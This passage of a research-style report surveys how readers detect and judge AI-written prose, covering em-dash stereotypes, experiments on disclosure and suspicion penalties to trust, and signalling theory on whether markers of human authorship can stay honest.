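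Editors may have been just as careful as before. A noticeboard discussion can hold far more evidence than a one-line reason, and an editor who flags 50 pages because of one discussion has little need to repeat that evidence each time. Later readers, however, may see only that other people were suspicious, and not why.

The three most active editors adopted bare links first, and others followed about two months later. Bare links reached 53% of reasons in July in the full data, and 47% in September when those three editors are excluded. The trend therefore extends beyond the most active editors, though they made it look earlier and stronger.

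The researchers also tested whether editors' vocabulary was settling down, using a formula called Heaps' law:

V = K · N^β

Here N is the number of words written so far, V is the number of different words among them, and K and β are fitted to the data. A lower β means that new words appear more slowly. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the guide and 0.60 for the others, so doubling the amount of text increased the number of different words by about 36% in the first group and 52% in the second. The guide may have narrowed editors' vocabulary, but editors who already preferred standard phrases may also have been more likely to cite it.

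Editors kept coming up with new reasons, but a small set of familiar complaints accounted for most of the reasons they gave. The researchers sorted the reasons into 467 labels, 212 of which they applied only once. Those 212 labels made up just over 1% of all uses.

### "This feels very chatgpt"

The survey also asked students about an invented conversation. Person A says it is never acceptable to "ghost" someone (cut off contact without explanation). Person B replies that ghosting can sometimes be a safe way to set a boundary, and Person A answers, "this feels very chatgpt".

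Some students explained the remark by pointing to features of B's reply, such as "those dash things". Others took it as a reproach, including one who wrote that it "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up", because other people will consider the speaker fake or inhuman. Person A could use the remark as a reproach even while believing that B had written every word.

Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that calling a text AI-generated can be a way to enforce writing norms. But they don't report how many students saw the remark as a reproach, and they also asked what effect the remark had on the interaction, which invited answers of this kind. The survey therefore shows that some young people understand this use of the phrase, but not how common the use is. Amazon reviewers apparently called shallow books "AI-generated" as an insult, which is some evidence that people also use the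 phrase this way outside a survey.

### Can a stereotype outlive the habit behind it?

Johnstone reports on Oxford University Press's blog that fewer and fewer young Pittsburghers use the city's dialect in daily life, while short performances of it are becoming more common. The performances depend on what people believe about the dialect, so they can continue without many everyday speakers.

The em dash may be going the same way. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 already use it far less often than people do, at least in web articles. Yet in surveys from June to October 2026, the Vermont students still named it as a sign of AI, with little disagreement. The stereotype may describe what they had been reading fairly well, since em dashes have become more common on the web and text from older models remains online. But it may mislead readers about an article from one of the newest models.

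Readers get little feedback that would correct a rule such as "em dashes mean a chatbot wrote this." Someone who decides that a post came from a chatbot will rarely find out who wrote it, but will keep seeing jokes about AI writing and lists of its supposed signs that reinforce the rule. The rule could even become more accurate if people give up em dashes to avoid suspicion, because the dashes that remain would be more likely to come from a model.

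A feature can also acquire a new meaning. According to *The History of Yinz and the Outlook for Pittsburghese*, "yinz", the local plural of "you", can now suggest youthful urban hipness. The em dash could similarly come to suggest a stubborn human writer, though nobody has yet shown that readers take it that way.

### Does a model have an accent?

People acquire an accent by growing up among others who speak that way, and they can use it to express where they belong. They may also change how they speak because of what other people think of the accent, as when a Pittsburgher avoids "dahntahn" at a job interview. A model has no such community, and no social identity for its style to express. Its style usually changes from one version to the next because its training changed.

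This difference matters less for recognition than it may seem to. First-order indexicality requires only an observable correlation, such as the one between "tapestry" and chatbots. Most people who recognise Received Pronunciation don't speak it, so a register can also exist mainly in the minds of its audience.

The analogy with Pittsburghese is weaker on the question of who can correct the stereotype. Dennis, who had spent his life among people who spoke the dialect, disagreed with some of the words in books about it. The AI register has no native speakers who could object in the same way. Human writers who happen to share its features have the most reason to object, but their problem is that others keep mistaking them for machines.

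A different answer draws on the concept of "digital accents", which *Digital accents, homogeneity-by-design, and the evolving social science of written language* (Alvero, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2025) defines as associations between writers' social identities and features of their writing. For example, earlier research found that the content of college application essays was more strongly associated with applicants' socioeconomic background than their standardized test scores were. If everyone has a written accent, a model trained on human writing will resemble some groups more than others, and one study cited in the paper found that model text leaned towards the writing of high-income men.

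Alvero and colleagues attribute part of this to the filters that writing passes through before a model learns from it. They surveyed 259 teachers in Spanish–English programmes in the United States about pupils' use of African American English and other nonstandard varieties. Of these teachers, 65 considered it "extremely acceptable" for brainstorming and 58 for drafting, and the number tended to fall further as the work got closer to publication. The first drop is small, and they use the survey only as an illustration, but publishers and other gatekeepers plausibly have the same effect on a larger scale.

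This is a good reply to the claim that a model's style has no social origin, but it doesn't show that the style is any group's accent. High-income men write "tapestry" far less often than chatbots have, and Alvero and colleagues themselves report that model text varies less than the writing of the privileged groups it resembles. Digital accents can also be very faint. In one study of scientists' use of the past tense, the variation within each gender was nearly 50 times the average difference between men and women.

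Alvero and colleagues worry that a chatbot's default voice will make standardized American English seem like a "voice from nowhere". Agha similarly argues that people tend to notice an accent only when speech differs from what they take to be normal. Readers who have learned to recognize an AI voice no longer hear it as coming from nowhere, but they may attribute all of it to the machine. They would then notice the em dashes and balanced tone but still take the standard American grammar for granted.

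## Does believing that a machine wrote a text make people trust it less?

People usually trust a text less when they are told that its author used AI. Readers who suspect AI use often trust the author less too, but most readers don't seem to suspect it unless something prompts them. In recent experiments that never mentioned AI to readers, people trusted AI-assisted writing about as much as unassisted writing, or slightly more.

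Researchers need different experiments to measure the effects of disclosure, suspicion and style. A disclosure penalty is the drop in a reader's evaluation of a text or its author when someone states that AI was used. Researchers can measure it by showing people the same text with and without the statement. A suspicion penalty is the drop when a reader infers AI use that nobody has stated, so researchers have to find out what the reader believed. To measure the effect of the style itself, they have readers evaluate AI and human writing without mentioning AI.

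The prediction that readers will learn to distrust the style depends mainly on the suspicion penalty, the trust a text loses when readers suspect that AI wrote it. In a disclosure experiment, researchers tell readers that AI wrote the text, so readers don't need to recognise the style.

### Telling readers about AI

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 disclosure experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure mentioned only proofreading or added that a person had reviewed the output. It fell further when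 a third party exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing AI as a less legitimate way to do the job. Trust fell whether people disclosed their AI use voluntarily or because they were required to, according to the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments (OBHDP, 2025). But several of the tasks, such as grading and graphic design, have little to do with prose, so these results are about using AI in general, not about how it writes.

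When readers are told that AI wrote or edited a text, the penalty depends on the kind of text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2026), Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues had 261 people in Japan read texts such as a thank-you letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel, and rate each author. GPT-4o had written all the texts, with minor human corrections. The researchers then told participants that AI had written or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences it had supposedly written or edited, and asked for the ratings again.

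Across 990 evaluations, participants lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability more when the stated AI share was larger. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell more for letters to friends and other personal messages than for descriptive writing, but ratings of competence fell less. One participant felt that even a little AI in an apology made its sincerity doubtful. People who knew more about AI reacted less strongly. The design may exaggerate the effect, because asking people twice encourages them to change their answers. Each participant also rated four texts and would have known after the first that the study was about AI.

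In 132 comments, participants called the writing mechanical, cold or unnatural, often to explain why they had lowered their ratings. One wrote that a text "felt more mechanical" after the disclosure, although the words had not changed. Readers like this one objected to the style after they came to believe that a machine had written the text.

Labels affect literary taste in a similar way. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) showed 556 people pairs of passages that told the same story in a given style, one from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and one by GPT-4. Participants chose the passage that matched the style better. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Some of the 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the human label named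 him. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on AI judges, whose gap with the original labels was 34.3 points.

The evidence is less clear on whether readers forgive small amounts of AI help. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages in an experiment with 547 people. But *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which using AI made an apology seem less sincere, though less so when the writer had used it only to translate or correct grammar. That would be good news for people who write in a second language, but it conflicts with what Schilke and Reimann found about proofreading.

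News publishers have also seen this loss of trust. Liz Lohn, the *Financial Times*' director of product and AI, told Tech Monitor that AI disclaimers erode trust, and that some readers had cancelled their subscriptions because they thought the paper contained too much AI material. However, readers showed this distrust before most people had used chatbots, so they are very unlikely to have learned it from chatbot words such as "delve" and "tapestry". Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* looks back on a 2022 paper titled "News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less", and Dibia cites an earlier finding that readers preferred news articles with a human byline to identical ones with a computer's.

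### The replicant effect

The classic experiments on this question predate ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine they were looking for somewhere to stay and to rate how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. Humans had written all the profiles. In the first experiment, one group believed this, while the other watched a video of an invented AI system that supposedly wrote profiles for hosts. The analysis included 389 people, and both groups had an average trust score of 66.64 out of 100.

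Jakesch and colleagues then told new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the others. This time, people trusted a host less if a label attributed the profile to AI or if they suspected AI had written it. This distrust appeared only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture. The researchers called it the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

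One plausible reason is that guests can't use AI writing to choose between hosts if every host uses it, but when only some do, a guest may wonder why a particular host didn't bother to write a few sentences. If so, the loss of trust should be greatest while readers see a mix of human and AI writing, as they do now, and could shrink if almost everybody used AI.

Participants also tended to suspect the same profiles, which suggests that they shared a stereotype of AI writing as early as 2019. Their suspicions were all wrong, because no machine had written any of the profiles. When participants form their own suspicions, it is hard to tell whether suspicion lowers trust, because a vague profile might seem both machine-written and untrustworthy without one impression causing the other. Labels avoid this problem because the researchers decide which profiles get them.

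According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), later researchers found the replicant effect in chats, online dating and email. But the researchers in the email study told recipients that AI had helped, so their study measured a disclosure penalty as this report defines it.

### Suspicion in book reviews

Dibia searched Amazon book reviews for suspicions of AI authorship that reviewers raised without a researcher asking. Across all book categories, the reviewer suspected AI authorship in 38 of the low-rated reviews (4.4%). Of these, 68% gave one star, compared with 50% of the other low-rated reviews. Complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were also more common in them.

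Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, but disappointment with a book may just as well have led to the accusation. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, which predate ChatGPT, of being machine-written. Style was only one of several grounds for the accusations. Of the 36 that could be classified, eight rested mainly on the prose and seven came with no evidence.

Dibia found no sign that suspicion hurt sales. Accused books had a median position of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7.0 for the others, and the difference was not significant. The most accused book had an overall rating of 4.1 stars. But every book in the sample was a bestseller, so the study would have missed any book that suspicion kept off the lists.

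### A correlation on LinkedIn

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, studied both unlabelled AI writing and readers' suspicion that a text is AI-written. They took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, rewrite each one with four different prompts. Each of 214 LinkedIn users then rated one original post and three rewritten ones. Joos and colleagues didn't mention AI until after the ratings, when they asked the users which posts a person had written without it.

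Rewriting changed trust by 0.016 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval, −0.093 to 0.125, rules out all but a small average effect. Participants judged authorship correctly 49% of the time, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers. They assumed a human author by default, and called the original posts human three times as often as they called them AI.

In a final questionnaire, 64% of participants said they had considered whether a post sounded like AI when judging it. The more strongly people agreed with this, the lower they tended to rate the AI-altered posts compared with the human ones (r = −0.176). The correlation is weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation, and Joos and colleagues state that it does not show a causal effect. Participants answered after the authorship task, which may have influenced how they remembered making their earlier judgements.

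The results for the two models also count against a simple link between recognizing AI text and distrusting it. Participants identified Claude's posts as AI-altered more often than Gemma's (49% versus 37%), yet rated Claude's posts 0.18 points more trustworthy. Claude's better writing may have outweighed any suspicion it caused.

Even explicit AI labels don't always make people trust a text less. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang, who put an AI label on both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content. The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found either.

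### Do readers suspect AI without a prompt?

Zhu and Molnar tested this in November 2024 with 647 people in the United States. Participants imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex, which was either a thank-you message from a friend, a nanny job application, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Some participants were told that Alex had written every word, some that a chatbot had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about authorship, as with most real emails.

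Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The scores below are standardised, so zero is the average for all participants.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| Nothing about authorship | 0.43 |
| It could be either Alex or a chatbot | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote the email | −0.94 |

Telling readers that AI wrote the email lowered their impression of Alex by 1.69 standard deviations, a very large effect. But readers who were told nothing about authorship judged Alex almost the same as those who knew Alex had written it, and the difference of 0.07 standard deviations was not significant. Mentioning only the possibility of AI lowered readers' impression by 0.43 standard deviations compared with when they knew Alex was the author.

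Zhu and Molnar use a simple model to estimate how suspicious people were. If a reader thinks there is a probability p that a chatbot wrote the email, the reader's impression should be a weighted average of the impressions for the two known cases:

I(uncertain) = (1 − p) × I(human) + p × I(AI)

Solving for p gives

p = (I(uncertain) − I(human)) / (I(AI) − I(human))

This comes to 19.4% for the people who knew it could be either, and about −3%, effectively zero, for those who received no information. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. They also thought their friends, relatives and close colleagues were less likely to do this than the general public.

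This is strong evidence that the style was not putting readers off in late 2024, because the emails came from a chatbot and nobody had disguised the fact. But the emails were hypothetical, and people may read a real job application more critically. The formula also assumes that being unsure who wrote an email is no worse than the average of being sure a person did and being sure a machine did, but some people may resent having to wonder.

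Readers may have become more suspicious since then, although the LinkedIn participants still assumed by default that a human was the author. *The Disclosure Dilemma* found much the same with public health messages. Audiences did not suspect undisclosed AI use in professional-quality text, but they trusted the source much less when they learned about it later. An organisation that doesn't disclose its use of AI may therefore avoid a small loss of trust at first but risk a larger one if readers find out.

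### Can disclosure raise trust?

Believing that a machine wrote a text seemed to make people trust it less in one experiment, published in January 2026. *LLM or Human?* recruited 69 people with expertise in machine learning, who had all used language models. They judged three kinds of research abstracts: ones written by a paper's own authors, ones that a small Llama model had written from the rest of the paper, and authors' abstracts that the model had rewritten. One group knew how each abstract had been written, and the other had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

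| Who wrote the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| The authors, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| The model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) takes this as evidence that disclosure dispels suspicion and increases trustworthiness. This reading is fair for the edited abstracts, where the difference was 0.55 points. Readers who knew about the editing trusted these abstracts at least as much as those written by the authors alone, and many researchers would have to disclose this kind of AI use.

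The evidence is much weaker for abstracts that the model wrote by itself. *LLM or Human?* reports that disclosure made trust positive here too, because average trust was significantly above zero among readers who knew but not among readers who guessed. But the two averages, 0.54 and 0.51, are nearly the same, and the tests compared each with zero instead of with each other.

The readers who had to guess knew that a model might have written the abstract, and the researchers asked them to think about it, so the experiment compares disclosure with prompted suspicion. Most people who open a paper have no such prompt. Zhu and Molnar's results partly agree with the experiment's, since people thought better of Alex when they knew Alex had written the email than when they were unsure. The results differ for text written entirely by a model, where disclosure led to much worse judgments for an email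 but not for an abstract.

The readers and the kind of writing may explain this. Nakano and colleagues found milder reactions among people who knew more about AI, and the harshest reactions to personal messages. Machine-learning researchers know a lot about AI, and an abstract is not a personal message. They mostly want to know what the paper found, while the recipient of a thank-you note wants to know whether the sender is grateful. However, according to Dibia's summary of Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure lowered trust whether or not participants already suspected AI. Disclosure may therefore help only with some readers, or only when it reveals that a person did most of the work.

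### The style with no mention of AI

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how unlabelled AI writing affects readers. In the main study, 1,501 adults in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's agreement score, bullet points or full text, and the writer could edit it. Writers made edits only 23% of the time, and they preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

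A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes, without any mention of AI. The next table shows some of the differences between AI-assisted and human paragraphs, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Attribute | Effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
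| Angry | −3.7 |

AI assistance also made writers seem better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same directions. Writers seemed more alike with AI assistance, with less variation on 22 of the 29 attributes. It helped most when a writer's own paragraphs made a poor impression. Writers who had seemed unusually lacking in confidence gained 18.3 points on confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6.

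In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affected trust when money was at stake. They gave 802 new readers 20p at a time and let them send any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive triple the amount sent and could return some of it. Readers sent AI-assisted writers an average of 1.56p more. Another 7,996 readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs slightly more persuasive, by 1.41 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

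Some of these readers may have suspected AI, but any penalty for that was too small to cancel the advantage. However, the game measures whether readers trust a stranger to share money, which is different from believing what the stranger has written. The paragraphs also differ in more than style, because a model given only one agreement score has to supply the reasons as well as the wording. Impressions changed about half as much when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

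The extra trust was only 0.58p where AI had changed readers' impressions little, and 2.49p where it had changed them a lot. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion specifically causes the effect, but weak originals could also explain it. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was poor, so the gain may be larger partly because the AI version was compared with a worse paragraph. This could also help explain why rewriting made no difference on LinkedIn, where the original posts were already fairly polished.

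### What would show that readers are learning?

If people are learning to distrust the style, the same readers should trust it less over time. Falling trust alone would not be enough, because people might become more sceptical of everything they read. Researchers would need to follow a group of readers and give them both texts in the AI style and comparable texts without it on each occasion. If S is the average trust in the first kind of text and P the average trust in the second, the measure of learning is

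(S₂ − P₂) − (S₁ − P₁)

where the numbers stand for an earlier and a later occasion. A negative result would mean that the style had lost trust relative to other writing. The texts should be new each time but in the same style, since a newer model might simply write differently. The researchers should also say nothing about AI until the last ratings are in, because Zhu and Molnar found that merely raising the possibility lowers them. They could then test who recognises the style. If learning is the cause, trust should have fallen most among the people who do.

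None of the studies reported here has made this measurement. Comparing the Airbnb experiments of 2019 with the LinkedIn experiment of 2026 can't replace it, because the readers, texts and questions all differ. Comparing experienced with inexperienced AI users at a single time is also weak evidence, because people who choose to use AI a lot may have been more tolerant of it from the start. Schilke and Reimann found the disclosure penalty even among frequent users, while Nakano and colleagues found milder reactions among people with more AI knowledge. In their article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common. It could fade even while readers get better at spotting the style.

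Röttger and colleagues may already have data on whether individual readers change. To reach their target sample size, they let 1,469 readers from their main study take part again about five months later. Both times, these readers rated human and AI-assisted paragraphs on the same 29 attributes, with no mention of AI. A reanalysis could show whether the AI-assisted writers' advantage in clarity or confidence had shrunk for these readers. Five months is a short time, though, and the trust game used different readers. Dibia offers the Amazon figures as a baseline for later comparison, but new reviews would mostly come from new reviewers, so they could show that accusations had become more common but not that any one reader had changed.

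## What does signalling theory predict when fluent prose costs nothing?

Signalling theory predicts that once anyone can produce fluent prose without effort, readers will learn very little about the author from fluency. This happens even if readers can't recognise machine-written text, as long as they know a machine could have written it. A marker of human authorship can still work only if it is harder for machine users to produce than for other writers, or if people who fake it risk a heavy enough penalty.

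### Spence's job market

Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they rely on what they can see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) divides these visible characteristics into indices, such as age, which applicants can't choose, and signals, such as education, which they can change at a cost. The cost includes time and effort as well as money.

Spence's example has two kinds of worker. One kind produces 1 unit of value for the employer and the other produces 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y\* of education will produce 2 and that everyone else will produce 1, and pays them accordingly. Extra education beyond y\* brings no extra pay, and neither does any amount below it, so each worker either gets exactly y\* or gets none. The less productive workers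 choose none if

1 > 2 − y\*

and the more productive workers choose y\* if

2 − y\*/2 > 1

Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, education raises any worker's pay by 1, but it costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75. Only the more productive workers therefore choose it, and the employer's belief turns out to be right even though education has made nobody more productive. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two groups make different choices and nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone.

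If y\* were only 0.4, both groups would get the education. The employer would find that educated workers produce 1.5 on average (if the two groups are the same size) and would cut their pay to 1.5. Education would still be worth getting, because workers without it would earn only 1, but the employer could no longer use it to tell the two groups apart. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which different kinds of people send the same signal.

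If education cost nothing, no education threshold y\* could separate the two groups, because the less productive workers could always match the others. Likewise, a polished cover letter can't separate stronger applicants from weaker ones when a chatbot can write it for either in seconds.

Losing a signal can leave everyone better off. If the two groups are the same size and nobody signals, everyone earns 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so both groups are worse off. But the employer in this example hires everyone, and total output is the same with or without the signal. Losing the signal matters more when an employer must choose one of 60 applicants.

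### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for animal displays. A peacock's long tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) argues that a male who has survived with such a handicap has passed a test of quality, so females benefit from preferring him. A weaker male can't bluff, because he couldn't survive with the same tail. In 1990, Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm this "handicap principle", and many biologists concluded that honest signals have to be costly.

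Spence's conditions require a difference in cost between the two groups, but not waste. If honest signals had to be wasteful, writers might have to waste effort to prove that they are human. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) argue that Grafen's own model supports only the narrower claim that costs must differ, and they tested the two ideas against each other with 196 students in Budapest.

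In each round, a computer secretly made some of the students "high-quality" signallers and others "low-quality" ones. Each signaller chose one of two symbols and sent it to another student, the receiver, who decided whether to give the signaller a prize of 1,200 forints. All signallers wanted the prize, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one. The researchers varied what the symbols cost.

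It made no significant difference whether high-quality signallers had to pay for the more expensive symbol, got it free or even received a small payment for using it. Between 57% and 60% of signals were honest in each case. The difference in cost between the two types of signaller mattered much more:

| Extra cost of the more expensive symbol | Honest signals |
|---|---|
| None for either type | 49% |
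| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% |
| 1,500 forints for low-quality signallers, 200 for high-quality ones | 71% |

Only in the last case could high-quality signallers profit from the expensive symbol while low-quality ones could not. The students still fell far short of perfect separation, and receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. But the experiment is good evidence that the difference in cost between signallers matters more than the cost itself. A mathematical model in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* also shows that honest signals can be free, or even benefit the sender directly.

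### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The main evidence that text that takes little effort to write can destroy a signal comes from Freelancer.com, where employers advertise short jobs and freelancers apply with a written proposal and a bid. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal out of 18, mainly on how well it suited the job, including whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. The website's records also showed how long freelancers took to apply after opening an advertisement.

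Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much like education in Spence's example. The same freelancer wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent more time on them, although the average time per proposal was only about a minute and a half. Among the freelancers who got jobs, those with better proposals were more likely to finish the work and receive five stars. Employers preferred better proposals, and an improvement of one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was $149.

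In the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth only $14.85, and better proposals no longer predicted five-star work. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The longer freelancers spent on these proposals, the lower the proposals tended to score, so a good proposal was no longer a sign of effort.

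Employers could not see who had used the tool, but they seem to have become less impressed by good proposals in general. Proposal scores varied more than before, so the cause was not that all proposals had started to look the same. This change affected good proposals in general, whereas the suspicion penalty falls on a particular author. A well-tailored proposal still helped a freelancer in 2024, but it helped less than before. Signalling theory by itself predicts this decline. For readers to think worse of fluent writers than of clumsy ones, they would also have to believe that fluent writers are more likely to lack something readers care about.

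The proposals also suggest that fluency was not worth much to employers even before ChatGPT. Employers were willing to pay for tailoring then, but Galdin and Silbert found no significant value in a group of more general qualities that included clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience. A freelancer could send one well-written proposal to a hundred employers, so good English revealed little about interest in any one job. Chatbots have since made it easy to tailor proposals as well.

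Comparing two periods can't show that chatbots caused the whole fall in value, because the average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63 and chatbots changed coding itself. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%.

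The 19% figure comes from this model, not from observed hiring. The researchers also had to infer ability from how freelancers bid and how much effort they made. The simulation removes the signal completely, while real employers in 2024 still gave it about 58% of its earlier value. The mechanism is still plausible, because employers would have little else to judge ability by without informative proposals. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they could not easily compete on price, and their reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

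### When does a marker of human authorship work?

The reasoning about tailored proposals also applies to humanness markers, which are features that a writer adds or keeps to be taken for a human author. A tailored proposal used to signal effort, and a humanness marker signals that the writer did not use a machine.

Let B be the benefit of being believed human, c_H the cost of the marker to someone who writes without a machine, and c_M its cost to a machine user who wants to pass as human. The marker separates the two groups if

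c_H < B < c_M

The first part makes the marker worthwhile for human writers, and the second makes it not worthwhile for machine users. Suppose B is 10.

| Cost to human writers | Cost to machine users | Who uses the marker? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | Human writers only |
| 1 | 1 | Both |
| 12 | 12 | Neither |

Suppose a marker brings a benefit of 10, and using it costs a human writer 4 and someone using a chatbot 15. The human writer gains 6 by using it, and the chatbot user would lose 5. A deliberate typo might cost either of them only 1, because a chatbot can add one on request. Both would then gain 9, so both would use typos. Once readers noticed that typos were just as common in machine-written text, they would stop rewarding them.

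The last row shows why cost alone is insufficient. If a marker has the same cost and benefit for both groups, either both find it worthwhile or neither does, however high the cost. A writer who spends an hour on a marker proves nothing if a machine user would have to spend the same hour and would gain as much from it. *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, an article from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research about a recent theory of animal signals, states that deception can thrive when different individuals face the same trade-off between costs and benefits. István Zachar, one of the biologists behind the theory, suggests asking what it would cost a particular individual to fake a signal rather than how costly the signal is.

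Most people who use a chatbot to write a text could write it themselves, and if they did, they would no longer be faking. A useful marker of authorship therefore has to be easy for someone who wrote the text to provide but hard for a chatbot to supply. Answering unexpected questions about an essay might qualify, since a student who worked out the argument can answer more easily than one who pasted it in. But a student who carefully studied a chatbot's essay could also pass, so the test is better evidence of understanding than of authorship.

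A marker that costs human writers 4 and machine users 15 separates the two groups only while the benefit of being believed human is between those numbers. If the benefit is 20, perhaps because a publishing contract depends on it, machine users will produce the marker too. If it is only 3, human writers won't produce it either. Some human writers may also find the marker unusually hard to produce. Someone whose cost is 12 would do better without it when the benefit is below 12, and readers who rely on the marker would then mistake that person for a machine user.

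In this example, human writers give up 4 to be believed, which they could once take for granted and many still can. When nobody mentioned chatbots, Zhu and Molnar's readers gave the sender full credit for the email, so B, the sender's gain from using a marker, was close to zero. Signalling theory therefore predicts that people will start using markers when they expect readers to be suspicious, not simply when chatbots become common.

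### Can a cheap marker stay honest?

People often believe statements that take little effort to make, even from people who could gain by lying. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, explain how this can happen without any waste. In their simplest model, an animal can advertise any quality up to its true one without any loss, but dies if it exaggerates. This penalty for lying keeps all the animals truthful, so none of them loses anything.

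A real example is the sparrow, whose dark throat patch indicates how well it fights. The patch takes very few resources to grow, but other sparrows can easily test a bird by challenging it, and they attack those whose patches exaggerate their strength. A peahen can't test a peacock's genes in the same way, so peacocks need a tail that takes a lot of resources to grow.

Among people, lawsuits and damaged reputations can replace these attacks. Lachmann and colleagues describe a dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer promised 30 might sue, but a buyer promised 10 would have little reason to complain. This kind of punishment applies only to false claims that help the liar, and honest dealers can describe their cars at no cost.

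The same could apply to a typo, or to a plain statement such as "I wrote this myself". Suppose that the marker costs everyone 1, being believed human is still worth 10, and anyone exposed as a fake later loses 40. If p is the chance of exposure, the expected cost of faking is

1 + 40p

With a 30% chance of exposure, faking costs 13, which is more than the benefit, so the risk deters machine users. With a 10% chance, it costs only 5 and is worthwhile. The break-even point is 22.5%. If the penalty were heavier, a lower chance of exposure would be enough to deter faking. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* reaches a similar result with a model in which individuals have no memory and punish those who deceive them. Deception persists in that model unless the punishment is harsh enough to make signals reliable.

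Lachmann and colleagues show that honesty becomes costly when receivers sometimes misread a signal and punish honest senders. If f is the chance that a human writer is wrongly exposed, the marker costs that writer 1 + 40f. The table uses the hit rates and false alarm rates from the first round of Russell and colleagues' experiment, and assumes that a reader's suspicion alone brings the full penalty.

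| Who judges the text? | Cost to human writers | Cost to machine users | Who uses the marker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who often use chatbots for writing (3% false alarms, 93% hits) | 2.2 | 38.2 | Human writers only |
| Readers who don't (52% false alarms, 57% hits) | 21.8 | 23.8 | Neither |

The inexperienced readers would deter machine users, but they would deter human writers almost as strongly. A community that wants to punish fakes therefore needs good evidence about authorship as well as harsh penalties.

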